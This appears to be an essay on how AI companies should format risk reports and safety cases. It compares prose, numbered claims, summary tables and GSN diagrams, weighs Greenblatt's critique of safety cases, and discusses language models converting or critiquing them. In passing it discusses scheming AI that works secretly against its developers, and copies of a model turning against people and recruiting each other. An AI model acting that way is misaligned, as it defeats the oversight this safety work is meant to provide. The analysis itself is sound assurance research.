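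Redaction does the most damage to free prose. If a company cuts sentences from a paragraph, a reader may not know which conclusion depended on them. In the summary table, the claim stays in place and the last column records what is missing. A blank circle in a diagram also shows where evidence is missing, but the diagram's structure can reveal information. If a published diagram has a single circle under a branch about insiders stealing the model, an attacker learns that the company relies on one piece of evidence there, even if the company has blacked out the text.

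If a report is revised often, it helps to use a format that records which claims depend on which. If an incident casts doubt on Claim 3, the writer can use the "Rests on" column to find Claim 7. GSN's arrows show the same dependencies, but somebody then has to redraw the diagram. Claim numbers help only if they stay fixed. If Claim 6 in February becomes Claim 4 in August, reviewers have to work out which changes are real. A company can avoid this by never reusing the number of a claim it has dropped.

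When a report presents the same argument twice, the two versions can become inconsistent. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022) compares graphical arguments to a "visual index" of the reasoning and evidence in a safety case, and an index has to match its text. Suppose the writers weaken a claim in the prose after a reviewer objects, but nobody updates the diagram. An executive who looks only at the diagram will then approve the stronger claim. Samwald and colleagues address this problem in the EU code by noting under their diagrams that the text of the commitments and measures takes precedence. A risk report could adopt the same rule, which would settle which version counts but wouldn't help an executive who hadn't read the text.

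Numbered claims with a summary table therefore look like the best default. A small diagram is worth adding where many claims depend on a single claim, as several of Anthropic's claims depended on its claim about covert capabilities. A full diagram may still suit the company's safety engineers, who have time to learn the notation and would use it regularly.

Any of the designs also needs a place to list the risks that the company left out. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by an outside reader of Anthropic's 104-page February report, proposes a "Risks Not Considered" section that gives the reason for omitting each risk. In some cases a sentence or two would be enough. The list would still miss risks that nobody at the company had thought of, but it would separate those from risks that the company knew about and chose not to discuss.

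### Should the company be arguing for safety at all?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks companies should put less effort into arguing that their models are safe. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he writes that safety cases would have "bad epistemic effects", meaning that researchers who set out to show why a model is safe would reason worse. He also thinks a company would want its safety case to make it look good, and very likely wouldn't stop if it failed to produce a convincing one. He would rather companies compiled the important evidence for and against danger, including incidents, interviews with employees and cases where the evidence is too thin to rule a risk out. Unlike the risk reports Anthropic publishes, the kind he proposes need not estimate the size of the risk.

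In another essay, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (January 2025), Greenblatt considers a future AI that outperforms top human experts. He takes 0.25% as a rough limit for the existential risk one company may cause over its lifetime. Suppose very favourable evidence brings the chance that the AI is scheming, or secretly working against its developers, down to 3%. To get from 3% to 0.25%, the company would still need further evidence that is about 13 times as likely if the AI is safe as if it is not. Greenblatt gives companies less than a 20% chance of managing this if they build such an AI within four years, and he doesn't expect any of them to hold back if they can't. He worries that people are designing tests for safety cases that would support the argument if passed but change nobody's actions if failed.

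Greenblatt also considers the objection that the burden of proof should be on developers, who can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it. On this view, when evidence is sparse, a failed safety case leads to the conclusion "the company can't show that this is safe", which sounds like a reason to pause. A collection of evidence may instead lead to "there is no compelling evidence of danger", which sounds like permission to go ahead. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but he expects that an emphasis on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws would not be enough to trigger strong action.

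Feakins and colleagues reply that this criticism applies to badly done safety cases. In their field, engineers are supposed to gather evidence about risk throughout development, and the safety case organises that work. They identify hazards, reduce the risk from each one, record what remains and build the argument from the results. For example, developers can't remove everything relevant to weapons from a model's training data, but they can train the model on human feedback, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and then have a named "risk owner" decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A writer who starts early can see which evidence is missing while there is time to collect it.

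They overstate the disagreement a little by saying Greenblatt thinks safety cases are not useful. He thinks developers should plausibly try to write one and include it in the risk report, where others can criticise it. The rest of the dispute is partly because one side describes how safety cases ought to work while the other predicts how AI companies will behave, and both could be right.

Some people who have worked on AI safety cases found that the work helped them think. Joshua Clymer, whose views appear in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, expects most of the value of safety cases to come from making researchers' reasoning clearer. Clymer gives the example of a fault that is too rare to show up in testing but common enough to occur in use, in which one copy of a model might turn against people and persuade the other copies to do the same. Thinking about how to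 rule this out led Clymer to the idea of using varied models that are unlikely to fail in the same way. Clymer still prefers risk reports in the near term, because safety cases take more work and would restrict AI development more.

Bowman recalls that Anthropic's team had practised on hypothetical future models before writing about a real one. The real model "changed our focus quite dramatically", because the team had to find out exactly what security and interpretability evidence it had. This supports working on a real model, but a team might have learned just as much by compiling evidence about one without arguing for any conclusion.

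Greenblatt's objection applies equally to a safety case in free prose, so very little of this dispute concerns format. It matters more whether the writers settle on the conclusion before they see the evidence. The rules differ on this point. The EU code calls for a justification that the risks are acceptable, which is effectively a safety case, though it also directs companies not to proceed if the risks are unacceptable. California's summaries are closer to Greenblatt's proposal, but they can be much thinner than the evidence he has in mind.

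Format can help a little. A summary table could start from the question "How likely is serious harm?" rather than a claim that the system is safe, and have one column for reassuring evidence and another for worrying evidence. Changing the order of work would probably help more. One team could compile the evidence before anyone drafts an argument, and a different team could write the argument from that file. Greenblatt would ideally have outsiders with the same access as employees compile the evidence. Reviewers could then check whether the argument left out anything inconvenient.

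### Could language models do the converting?

A company would not have to choose one format for everyone if a computer could easily turn prose into a reliable diagram. Engineers automated some of this work before language models existed. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2023) reports that Denney and Pai generated safety cases for an unmanned aircraft at NASA from the results of formal verification.

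In an early test of a language model, Sivakumar and colleagues put 19 questions about GSN to GPT-4, 13 of them about the notation's rules. They then had it write 32 safety cases for an X-ray system and a car component that recognises tyre noise, and compared these with existing cases for the same systems. The prompts varied in how much they explained about GSN and the system's field. The team considered GPT-4's arguments "moderately accurate and reasonable", and they could come close in meaning to the existing cases.

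These results are mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable. They also concern a different task, since GPT-4 was writing new arguments rather than converting existing ones. Similarity to the original is a weak test of quality, because an argument that closely matches it will repeat its mistakes. GPT-4's relative success is also a little worrying, because it worked from prompts without running any tests on an X-ray system. If a model can write a plausible safety case this way, readers should give a company little credit for having one until they have checked the evidence.

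If the company has numbered a report's claims and recorded what each one rests on, a simple program can convert the report into a diagram. Free prose is harder to convert because the converter has to decide what the writer meant. For example, Anthropic's February report left out the premise that AI can't dangerously accelerate research without fully automating it. A language model could leave the premise out of the diagram too. It could also add the premise and label it as an addition, which would help reviewers a lot. But if it added the premise without a label, the diagram would look more complete than the report and would contain a claim that Anthropic never made.

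A converter could also lose a qualifier, for instance by dropping "somewhat likely" to fit a sentence into a box. If a report has 150 inference steps and the model converts each one correctly 99% of the time, there is about a 78% chance of at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. Many errors would be harmless, and one that creates a false gap might take a reviewer an hour to check against the original text. Errors that hide a real gap are more dangerous, because reviewers are less likely to investigate a step that looks sound. In the worst case, a regulator could accept an argument that the company never made.

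Sivakumar and colleagues also point out that GPT-4 could give different answers to the same prompt. If a company has a model redraw the whole diagram every six months, reviewers may struggle to tell changes in the argument from changes in the drawing. The company would do better to convert the report once, have a person check every box against the text, and afterwards change only the boxes whose text has changed. The prose would remain the official version, and each box would link to the paragraph it came from. With these precautions, easy conversion would reduce the need to choose between prose and diagrams. Outside reviewers could also make their own diagrams without waiting for the company's.

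Asking a model for objections is safer than relying on it for conversion. Viger and colleagues proposed using GPT-4 to suggest defeaters, but they had not tested the idea when Sivakumar and colleagues described it in 2023. Reviewers would lose only a few minutes on a bad objection, and a good one could reveal a missing hazard, like the allergic reactions in Hawkins's insulin pump example. The main danger is that people stop looking once the model runs out of objections.

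If a report argues that a model has no hidden goals, that model is a poor choice to critique it, because the model's honesty is in doubt. Before relying on any model as a critic, a company could test it by removing premises from old reports, inserting faulty inferences, and counting how many of these flaws the model finds.
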